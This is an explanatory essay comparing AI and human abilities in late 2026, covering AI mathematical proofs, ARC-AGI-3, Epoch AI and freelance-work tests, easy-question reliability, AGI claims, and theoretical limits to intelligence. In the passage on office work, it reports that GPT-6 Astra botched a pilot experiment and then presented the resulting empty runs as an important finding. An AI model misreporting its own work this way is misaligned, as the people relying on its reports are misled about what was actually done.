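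Developers can train a model most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and those tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up similarly. Benchmarks that lean towards checkable tasks will therefore tend to make AI look better, relative to people, than a fair sample of human work would.

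## At which tasks is AI ahead of people at the end of 2026, and at which behind?

AI is most clearly ahead of people at tasks where a computer can check the answer. Over six months in 2026, AI models went from solving a moderately famous mathematical problem to helping prove the best-known conjecture in mathematics. But the best model tested in July failed about five in six of the freelance projects it attempted. In November, several leading models could not reliably count the coffee mugs in a picture.

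### Mathematics

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where the zeta function equals zero. Knowing where these zeros are helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (August 2026) described how a staff member had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proportion of zeros known to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

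On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a complete proof that he had found with Claude. The proof is in Lean, a programming language in which people can write arguments that a computer can check step by step, and it has 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks that is probably more Lean code than people have ever written.

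Nobody has read the whole proof, so confidence in it comes from the checking. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers certify that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept every step. Two of those programs come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

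It is harder to say how much of the achievement is Claude's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge had the two of them combine a pair of ideas that already worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the situation in the real problem that resembled it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims, stresses that an exceptional mathematician guided the work for months, and doubts that current AI could have done it alone.

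So with this proof, one very good mathematician using Claude beat all mathematicians working without it. The closest rival was Alessandro Masullo, who had written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI, but he said it was far from ready.

AI has needed much less help with other problems. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, cites a report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt. (Williams puts the number at 706.) A month earlier, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. The model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, are "fatally flawed", in the words of Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. The prize question concerns smooth forces on the fluid, Quanta Magazine explains, because awkward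 forces can make a fluid behave oddly. Rumours about the proof's origins circulated among mathematicians, and OpenAI denied all the allegations. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem.

Open problems test whether AI is ahead of people better than benchmarks do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems. But somebody had to know the answers to mark them, so a high score shows only that AI can do what at least one mathematician has already done. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is stronger evidence, because nobody had found one in 167 years of trying.

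A company can set its models to work on hundreds of problems and announce only the ones they solve, so the announced successes may give a misleading picture. This is less of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis than for the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime advocate of AI safety whom Mowshowitz quotes, notes that people had named it in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. Still, we can't tell from one success how often AI solves hard problems in general, or much about how well it does in other subjects. Williams thinks we could be living in a world where AI solves the toughest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

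### Solving a problem and understanding it

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a statement called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. They also said that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

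Proving a famous theorem was long a good proxy for understanding, because for most of history anyone who proved one had to understand something new and could then teach it to others. The Riemann proof, released two months after the statement, shows that a theorem can be proved without giving people that understanding. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with the help of three companies' AI models. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements, none of which it proves outright.

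The natural reply is that a result counts no matter what produced it. Romero says we now know that the hypothesis is true, even without understanding how or why. This matters a lot because hundreds of papers and books explore its consequences, and anything they derived from the hypothesis alone is now established. Understanding may also come later, because Alpöge expects mathematicians to simplify the argument enormously, perhaps very soon.

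The medallists' objection is mainly about the purpose of mathematics, so it doesn't refute AI's lead at proving theorems. But explaining a proof to other mathematicians is also a task, and a good human author would consider 250,000 pages a poor explanation.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

An AI model has read more mathematics than any person could, and Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to remove that kind of advantage. The latest set, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, work out the goal, and then reach it. When the games came out, the best of the leading AI models scored 0.50%, according to Research & Development World.

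GPT-6 Astra did far better in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives its scores in two set-ups. In the standard one, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the other, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, also varied how much reasoning the model did:

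| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the second set-up than with maximum effort in the first. Its main difficulty in the standard set-up was therefore keeping track of what it had already worked out, and more reasoning only partly made up for that.

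The standard set-up is better for comparing AI models, because it treats every company's model alike. There is a good case for using the other set-up to compare AI with people, because people remember their last few moves without having to decide what to write down. Someone who forgot everything except their notes would also play badly. ARC Prize thinks, though, that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

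The human baseline came from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize had not selected for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. With its reasoning preserved and effort set to maximum, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

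Leaving out the players who gave up makes the baseline harder to beat than a typical person's performance. But the baseline is still a median, so about half of the people who finished a level did at least as well. Astra could beat the median on nearly every level and still lose to the best tenth of players, which would fall short of Amodei's "almost all humans".

Astra's 99.9% run, however, cost about $19,000. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. At that rate, the same money would have paid for nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

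By Chollet's measure, the result is better evidence of intelligence than a high exam score, though the result doesn't account for the experience that went into Astra's training. The games also have fixed rules and clear goals. ARC Prize said from the start that a top score would not prove AGI, and it still holds that view.

### Office and freelance work

OpenAI's own figures for Astra are much less impressive in professional work than in mathematics, although the company credits the model with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in such work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists scores of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a broad test of professional tasks.

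In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 tasks from its own employees' work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *Epoch Brief*, October 2026). Reviewers marked the results against the requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65%.

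Work that is 65% right can be useless to an employer. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who trusted the report would have been worse off than one who had no report. Fable 5.1 designed a cluttered chart despite seeing many examples of Epoch AI's house style, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clear, than at work that called for judgment.

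In November, Epoch AI repeated the test with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong found that none of the six met the employee standard.

This evidence comes from a single small organisation, whose work is mostly research about AI. The employee standard is a requirement rather than a human baseline, because nobody measured how often real employees meet every item on the list at the first attempt. Epoch AI removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch AI now partly automates that task in its daily work. Removing tasks once AI can do them is sensible for a test that looks for remaining gaps, but it keeps the scores down.

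The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of paid work. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis. According to The Decoder, the projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth an average of $600 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's version to be at least as good.

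The best AI scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 8.3%, and Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16%, which means it did about 38 of the 240 projects well enough. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives Fable 5's score as 15.8%, while Import AI (2026) gives 16.1%. Some of the improvement came from better software around the models. Newer models such as Fable 5.2 may well score higher.

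A score of 50% is a fairer test of whether an AI equals the professionals than 100%, because if two equally good freelancers did the same projects, each would match or beat the other at least half the time. Fable 5 scored far below 50%.

These figures are compatible with the 71% that GPT-5.2, a much older model, scored against professionals on GDPval. GDPval's tasks are limited pieces of work, while a freelance project may involve a 3D model or a finished video that a client would pay for. AI is close to professionals, or ahead of them, on many well-defined pieces of office work, but it does much worse when it has to deliver the whole job.

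Models also differ in their strengths. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on 206 professional tasks in 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering. A business that picks the best model for each job can therefore do more tasks well than it could with any one model.

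### Easy questions

Long projects give a model many chances to go wrong, but AI models also make mistakes on questions that take a person about a minute. In one example, the task is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from several companies get it wrong.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions of this kind, in 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same ability with small changes, such as different names or a different layout. Each model answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model is right on a single try, and how likely it is to answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which means 16 correct answers out of 16.

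| | Right on a single try | Right 16 times out of 16 | The same, for vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% | 26.1% |
| People | 90.8% | Not tested | Not tested |

Scores drop from the first column to the second mostly because 16 tries give a model more chances to make a mistake than one. A model that was right 97.8% of the time, and whose mistakes fell at random, would get 16 in a row right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra does much better than that because it gets a few questions wrong nearly every time and almost all the others right every time. This is useful to anyone who can find out in advance which questions it fails, but it also means that asking again hardly helps. Checking with another model may not help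 either. In one family, 15 of the 18 models in the study failed the same question.

In the table, people surprisingly scored lower than the leading models on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in a way that favoured people. They kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed at least once, and dropped every family whose original question fewer than three out of four people could answer. Before that second step, people were right only 80.3% of the time.

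Most of the human errors were slips. For example, three of four people missed or added a letter when they listed the capital letters in a sentence. Someone with an independent 9% chance of slipping on each question would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Real people might do better, since they could check their work or remember an earlier answer. But the study didn't test this, so it can't show that people are more reliable than AI, only that AI is less reliable than its single-try scores suggest.

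It does show that people and AI find different things hard. People were most accurate on questions about images and least accurate on mathematics and step-by-step procedures, and for AI it was the other way round. Visual errors made up 73% of the models' wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. More reasoning doesn't help much when a model has misread an image. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its 16-out-of-16 score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

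### Physical work

Seeing which objects are in front of others matters even more for a robot than for a program that answers questions. About one in six of the failures that Kelly and colleagues examined involved something partly hidden, such as keys bunched together on a ring. A robot that made the same mistake might pick up the wrong key or drop the whole bunch.

This is only indirect evidence, and direct comparisons between robots and people are much rarer than written tests. The AGI Society's list of proposed AGI tests includes Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a robot must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. It is a good test because almost any adult could pass it without special skill. For the same reason, a robot that passed might still be far behind an electrician at a skilled job such as rewiring the kitchen.

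Driving is the physical task with the best data. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, compared its cars' crashes over 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas, and found that its cars had far fewer crashes with injuries per mile. But Waymo did the analysis itself, its cars drive only in certain places, and the comparison is with ordinary drivers, many of whom are tired or distracted. The results are little evidence of how the cars compare with the most careful 1% of drivers.

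Factory robots have long been faster and more precise than skilled workers at certain repeated movements in workspaces that engineers have set up for the robots. People still seem to be ahead at manual work in unprepared places, such as a cluttered bathroom with a leaking pipe. This fits what Amodei said at Davos, where he put robotics in the step that would come only "eventually".

### Has AGI arrived?

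In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said, "AGI has arrived." The AGI Society points out that neither gave a definition or a test.

The society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It found evidence on several abilities that might count towards general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested Astra on others. It also warned against adding up the achievements of different systems. For example, a more capable internal model found the Navier-Stokes proof, and Astra only helped put it into a form a computer could check. A chess program, a driverless taxi and a theorem prover can each beat nearly everyone at one task without having general intelligence.

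Marcus answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. They had agreed that an AI able to do at least eight would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning the basics of a new video game within hours, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and converting ordinary written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Others are much harder, such as writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize or making a Nobel-quality discovery with little or no human help.

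The results of 2026 are relevant to some of these tasks. Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that it could learn many simple video games, and AI has become good at writing proofs that computers can check. The Riemann proof would be a good enough discovery to count, but Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies it. Together, these results are far from showing that AI can do eight of the ten tasks.

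In November, Marcus added that if AGI had arrived, the Riemann proof would not have needed a human mathematician. This argument is weaker than his list, because AGI usually means a system about as capable as a person, and no person had proved the hypothesis alone either. Claude's need for Alpöge shows that it isn't yet a fully independent mathematician of the highest rank, but that is a much higher standard than AGI.

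The best case for Brockman and Huang is that current models already have broader abilities than almost everyone. Suppose GPT-6.2 Astra and an experienced lawyer attempt the same 100 short written tasks, two from each of 50 fields, including law, chemistry, programming and medieval history. The lawyer might do better on the two legal tasks but would very probably do worse on most of the others. The same would happen to a chemist or a historian. Each expert still does something better than the model, but none could match it across all 100 tasks.

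In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick (2026) defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer, and concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there. He admits that this definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people, and most whole jobs. He also thinks the remaining gaps are no longer about simple errors. *Humanity's First Exam*, which came out two weeks later, gives some reason to doubt that, since Fable 5.2 got about one in 15 easy questions wrong.

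The argument from breadth holds if AI is compared with one person at a time across short computer tasks, where it probably is better than almost all humans at almost everything on the list. It doesn't hold if AI is compared on each task with people who have the skill, or if the tasks are whole projects. Brockman may be right by some reasonable definition of AGI, but OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and a model that could satisfy clients on only one freelance project in six didn't meet that standard.

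| Kind of task | Comparison group | Verdict | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving mathematical theorems | All mathematicians | AI ahead, sometimes with expert guidance | Companies choose which successes to announce |
| Explaining new proofs | Mathematicians | People ahead | Mostly one very long, very recent proof |
| Learning small, unfamiliar games | Members of the public who finished each level | AI ahead of the median | Depends on the set-up; no comparison with the best players |
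| Research and design work at Epoch AI | The standard for its employees | People ahead | Few tasks, one employer, no measured human score |
| Whole freelance projects | The professionals who did them | People far ahead in July 2026 | Leaves out the models released since then |
| Easy questions in text and images | Adults answering once | Leading AI models slightly ahead overall, but weaker on images | Nobody tested whether people are consistent |
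| Driving | Ordinary drivers in the same areas | AI ahead on injuries per mile | The company's own analysis, in limited areas |
| Manual work in unfamiliar places | Ordinary adults and skilled tradespeople | People probably ahead | Very few direct comparisons |

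## Is there an upper limit to intelligence?

AI has already proved theorems that had defeated every mathematician. How far it can go, there and elsewhere, depends partly on whether intelligence has a limit. People who say it has no upper limit may mean any of three things:

- Intelligence is unbounded, so it could go on growing for ever.
- There is a limit, but it lies far above the best people.
- Nothing stops machines at the human level.

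Altman's claim that no child will ever be smarter than AI could be true even if intelligence has an upper limit. A low limit that applied to both people and machines would even help his claim, because nobody could overtake a machine that had reached it. A barrier that kept only machines below the level of the smartest people would refute it.

### AIXI, the perfect agent

Marcus Hutter devised AIXI, the hypothetical agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, AIXI works roughly as follows:

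1. It starts with every environment that a program could describe, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. The result is a weighted mixture of all the worlds it might be in.
2. After each action it compares what happened with what each environment predicted. Environments that predicted it strongly gain weight, and those that ruled it out drop to zero.
3. It considers every possible plan, works out the total reward that the plan would bring in each remaining environment, and averages these totals using the current weights.
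4. It takes the first action of the best plan, then returns to step 2.

Suppose there are only two environments, each with a red button and a green one. The red button always gives 0.6 points. The green button gives nothing in the simpler environment, which has complexity 3, and 1 point in the other, which has complexity 5. The weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns the simpler environment a probability of 80%.

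If AIXI has only one press, red is better, since green gives 0.2 points on average. With ten presses, pressing red every time gives 6 points. Trying green first gives 10 points if green works, and otherwise 5.4 points from nine presses of red. The average is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5.4, or 6.32, so AIXI tries green. It has no separate preference for novelty, and explores only when it expects the knowledge to raise its later score.

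AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter score because the score is the weighted average that AIXI maximises. It doesn't do best in every environment. In the simpler one above, an agent that always pressed red would beat it by 0.6 points, but after weighting, that agent would lose more in the other environment than it gained in this one.

### A maximum, but no best machine

Intelligence has a maximum on this measure, but the definition already guaranteed a limit. Legg and Hutter capped the total reward in each environment at 1, and the weights add up to no more than 1, so no score can exceed 1. A count of theorems proved would have no such cap. The position of the maximum also depends on giving simple environments more weight, which Legg and Hutter justify by appealing to Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that appeal.

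Averaged over all computable environments, AIXI's method of prediction makes as few mistakes as any predictor could from the same data. An agent that has seen a coin land heads three times can't work out whether the coin is biased, however intelligent it is, because three tosses don't contain enough information. So there is a limit to how efficiently anything can learn, which matters for Chollet's idea of intelligence as well as for Legg and Hutter's.

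No computer can run AIXI. To assign the weights, it would need to find the shortest program for every environment, which means knowing which shorter programs will eventually produce an answer and which will run for ever. No general method can tell them apart. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) says the Legg-Hutter score is incomputable for the same reason, known as the halting problem.

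Programs can still approach AIXI. An approximation could consider only environments whose programs are at most 50 bits long and finish within a million steps, then raise both limits as computers improve. But each extra bit doubles the number of programs to check. Genewein and colleagues say that brute-force versions would need very rapid growth in computing power to become steadily more intelligent, and that cleverer versions exist but remain impractical.

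The scores of better and better machines therefore approach an upper limit without reaching it, just as 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 approach 1, so there is no best possible machine.

### Why better predictors must be more complex

AIXI takes only a few lines of mathematics to define, but Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that no computable learner is both nearly as simple and nearly as powerful. He considered programs that predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and gave them unlimited time, memory and data. A program counts as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

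For any such predictor, Legg constructs a sequence that defeats it by making each digit the opposite of what the predictor predicts. For example, if a predictor starts with 0 and afterwards repeats the last digit it was given, the first digit of the sequence is 1. The predictor then predicts another 1, so the next digit is 0, and the sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0. The predictor is wrong every time, even though the pattern is simple enough for a child to see.

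Generating the spoiler takes only the predictor's own program and a short instruction to reverse each prediction, so the spoiler is hardly more complex than the predictor. A predictor with a complexity of 500 bits must fail on some sequence whose complexity is also about 500 bits. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n or more. Legg also proved that slightly more than n is enough.

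He then showed that mathematics can't identify the most powerful predictors. For any consistent set of axioms, there is a level of complexity above which nobody can prove that a program learns every sequence up to a given complexity, even when it does. Legg put this level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of axioms, about as much information as a short sentence. Developers would have to find more powerful learners by experiment.

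These results are less of an obstacle in practice. One fixed, fairly simple predictor can learn any sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, though it needs an impractically large amount of computation. By the 300th digit, 2ⁿ exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, so it is hard to see how nature could produce the sequences that require complex predictors. But Legg's spoiler also works when the predictor's time or memory is limited. A predictor with one second per guess will fail on some sequence that takes only slightly longer than a second per digit to generate. A faster machine could learn that sequence but would fail on another one built the same way.

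### What physics allows

Real machines also need energy, space and time. Genewein and colleagues list four physical limits on any intelligence. The figures below follow from standard physics:

| Limit | What it restricts | Size of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer's principle | How little energy it takes to erase one bit | About 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann's limit | How fast matter can process information | About 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram |
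| Bekenstein bound | How much information fits in a given space with a given energy | Roughly 2 × 10⁴² bits for something with the size and mass of a brain |
| Speed of light | How fast the parts of a machine can communicate | 300,000 kilometres per second, over two million times as fast as the fastest nerve signals |

Landauer's principle is the easiest limit to compare with a brain. The minimum energy to erase a bit is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 kelvin (27°C), this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, the figure in the table. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so a machine using the same power at that temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

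Nobody knows exactly how much computation the brain does. It has about 100 trillion connections between nerve cells. If each carries about one signal per second, the total is 10¹⁴ signals per second. If each signal counts as one to 1,000 operations, to allow for processing inside the cells, the estimate is 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

A single operation can erase many bits. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the 20-watt machine could do 7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 70 to 70,000 times the estimate for the brain. This isn't a firm limit, because Landauer's principle applies only to erasing information, and a computer could in theory avoid most erasures.

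A machine also isn't limited to the brain's 20 watts. A data centre that used a gigawatt as efficiently as the brain does could run the equivalent of 50 million brains, which is also the population of Amodei's imaginary country of geniuses.

A larger machine, however, takes longer to send signals between its parts. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, so two parts on opposite sides of the planet could send a signal and get a reply only seven times per second. A machine that big could work on many things at once, but it would be slow at any line of thought that needed all its parts.

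These limits rule out unbounded intelligence for any machine of fixed size and energy, because it can store only so much and work only so fast. They are also far above what the brain achieves, which is good evidence that machines could do much more computation than brains, but weaker evidence that they could be much more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues point out that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every field, including chess, and that progress has come from better ways to search.

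### Hard and undecidable problems

Some problems would be too hard for even an enormous computer. One, called 3-SAT, is to find out whether any set of yes-or-no choices meets every condition on a list, where each condition can be met in three ways. A wedding planner's condition might be "invite Ana, or leave out Ben, or book the large room". With 100 choices there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. A machine that checked a billion billion per second could take 40,000 years, and each extra choice would double the time.

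For years, computer scientists relied on a conjecture that no method could avoid this kind of growth. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) states it as the claim that the worst-case time required is exponential. AI refuted the conjecture in October 2026. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster algorithm with no human input, and a version of the proof is in Lean. An internal OpenAI model independently reached a similar result.

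A supposed limit on all thinkers therefore turned out not to exist, but the discovery doesn't help the wedding planner. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the better of OpenAI's two algorithms tries every combination unless the problem has at least 2^131071 choices and conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a problem. The result also doesn't establish that P equals NP, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*. If P equalled NP, every problem whose answers are quick to check could also be solved reasonably fast, meaning in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

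A problem's worst cases are also a poor guide to its typical ones. Engineers use 3-SAT programs to check chip designs with many thousands of choices, because real designs have patterns that the programs can exploit. And people often don't need a perfect answer. A delivery firm that can't find the shortest route for its vans may accept one that is 1% longer.

Undecidable problems are worse, because no method solves all cases even with unlimited time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and it makes AIXI incomputable. If a checker could solve it, someone could write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, running forever if the prediction is that it will stop and stopping otherwise. The checker must be wrong about that program, just as Legg's predictors are wrong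 about their spoilers.

This rules out only a method that settles every case. It doesn't put any particular program beyond understanding, and a better thinker can settle more cases than a worse one. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists many results of this kind, including limits on what anything can learn or infer. They apply to people as well, so they give people no advantage over machines.

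### Experiments and forecasts

Faster thinking doesn't speed up the biological processes that clinical trials have to wait for. Suppose a drug takes eight years to develop, with two years for thinking and planning and six for trials. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would cut the total by only a quarter, to six years. It could save more time by choosing better drugs to test, since failed trials take time too. It could also replace some experiments with simulations, but only where existing knowledge of the body is good enough to make them reliable.

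In chaotic systems such as the weather, even perfect understanding has limited value, because small errors in the starting measurements keep growing. Suppose that errors double every two days. Then a forecast remains useful for

2 × log₂(largest acceptable error / starting error) days.

If the starting error is 0.1°C and the largest acceptable error is 3.2°C, the error can double five times, which takes ten days. Measuring ten times as precisely, to 0.01°C, allows about 3.3 more doublings, or 6.6 more days. Each further tenfold improvement adds another 6.6 days, so a millionfold improvement adds only about 40. The gains are probably smaller in the real atmosphere, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow much faster.

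A superintelligence might therefore be unable to say whether it will rain on a wedding three months away. It could still beat people at estimating the chance of rain or choosing a venue that works in any weather. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that it is hard to tell from all these limits whether a superintelligence could do specific things such as cure ageing.

### Gödel's theorem and the human mind

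None of the limits discussed so far lies at the human level. It would be an odd coincidence if one did, since the size of the human brain reflects how much food our ancestors could find and how large a head could pass through the birth canal. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least counting groups of AI systems working together. Showing that machines can't surpass people would require finding something people have that machines can't have.

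In 1961 the philosopher John Lucas thought he had found a limit on machines that doesn't apply to human minds, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument in two books. It starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem covers any set of axioms and rules that a computer can apply, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and that never proves anything false. For any such set, Gödel showed how to construct an arithmetical sentence that amounts to "these axioms do not prove this sentence". If the axioms proved that sentence, they would prove something false, so they don't prove it, which means it is true.

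The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that some program produces exactly the arithmetical truths that human mathematicians could ever establish.
2. Mathematicians trust their own methods. If they learned that this program captured those methods, they would conclude that it never produces a falsehood.
3. They could then construct the program's Gödel sentence and see that it is true.
4. The program can't produce that sentence, so it doesn't capture everything they can establish, which contradicts step 1.

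If this is right, no computer, however large, can match human mathematical understanding, because a bigger program would only have a different Gödel sentence.

Step 2 is the weak point. People might work like a program without ever learning which one. Nobody can work out the axioms an AI model reasons by from the billions of numbers inside it, and a brain may be just as hard to read. Mathematicians also can't be certain that their methods are sound. Gottlob Frege trusted his system of logic until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902. Without that certainty, mathematicians can conclude only that the Gödel sentence is true if the program never errs, which a computer can also prove.

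Another reply is that a machine doesn't have to keep to one set of axioms. It can add the Gödel sentence as a new axiom, construct the next one, and repeat the process, much as a person would. It can also guess. Gödel's theorem restricts systems that never prove a falsehood, whereas AI models and mathematicians both make mistakes.

Penrose argues that the brain relies on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate, perhaps involving the collapse of the quantum wave function. Few researchers accept this. Even if he is right, engineers might learn to build devices that use the same physics, so his argument would apply only to digital computers.

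Recent AI proofs undermine the broad idea that creative mathematics needs something beyond computation, but they don't refute the narrower argument made by Lucas and Penrose. That argument is consistent with computers proving anything that follows from fixed rules. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is in Lean, whose rules have a Gödel sentence of their own.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected mathematicians' responses to the results that OpenAI released in October. One of them, Roman Sauer, recognised an unusual technique of his own in the solutions to two very different problems, and called the solutions "deeply creative". The model had found new uses for a known idea, which is a large part of what mathematicians do.

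The advantage Lucas and Penrose claim for people would also be narrow. Nearly all the mathematics people do fits within standard set theory, so it doesn't depend on seeing the truth of that theory's Gödel sentence. An AI could lack this ability and still be better than every mathematician at almost everything they work on.

### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) accepts that thinking is a form of computation, but argues that nobody can produce human-like AI in practice by training it on data. It offers a mathematical proof.

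They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can collect as many examples as she likes of situations and of what people do in them, without any errors, and she can use any method of machine learning, including those that nobody has invented yet. The program she is looking for exists and fits on her computer. She doesn't even have to succeed every time, and her program only has to be slightly better than chance. In symbols, its success rate must be at least

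|B_s| / |B| + ε,

where |B| is the number of possible behaviours, |B_s| is the number that would be human-like in situation s, and ε is a small margin. If 10 out of 1,000 behaviours are human-like, guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and she has to do a little better than 1%.

The proof shows that a fast method of doing this would also solve a problem that computer scientists know to be intractable:

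1. In the known problem, one receives examples of inputs and outputs, along with a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every output perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. The task is to find out which is the case.
2. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method. Give it the examples as if they were situations and human behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make bad luck unlikely.
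4. If any of the programs clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is no good program to find.
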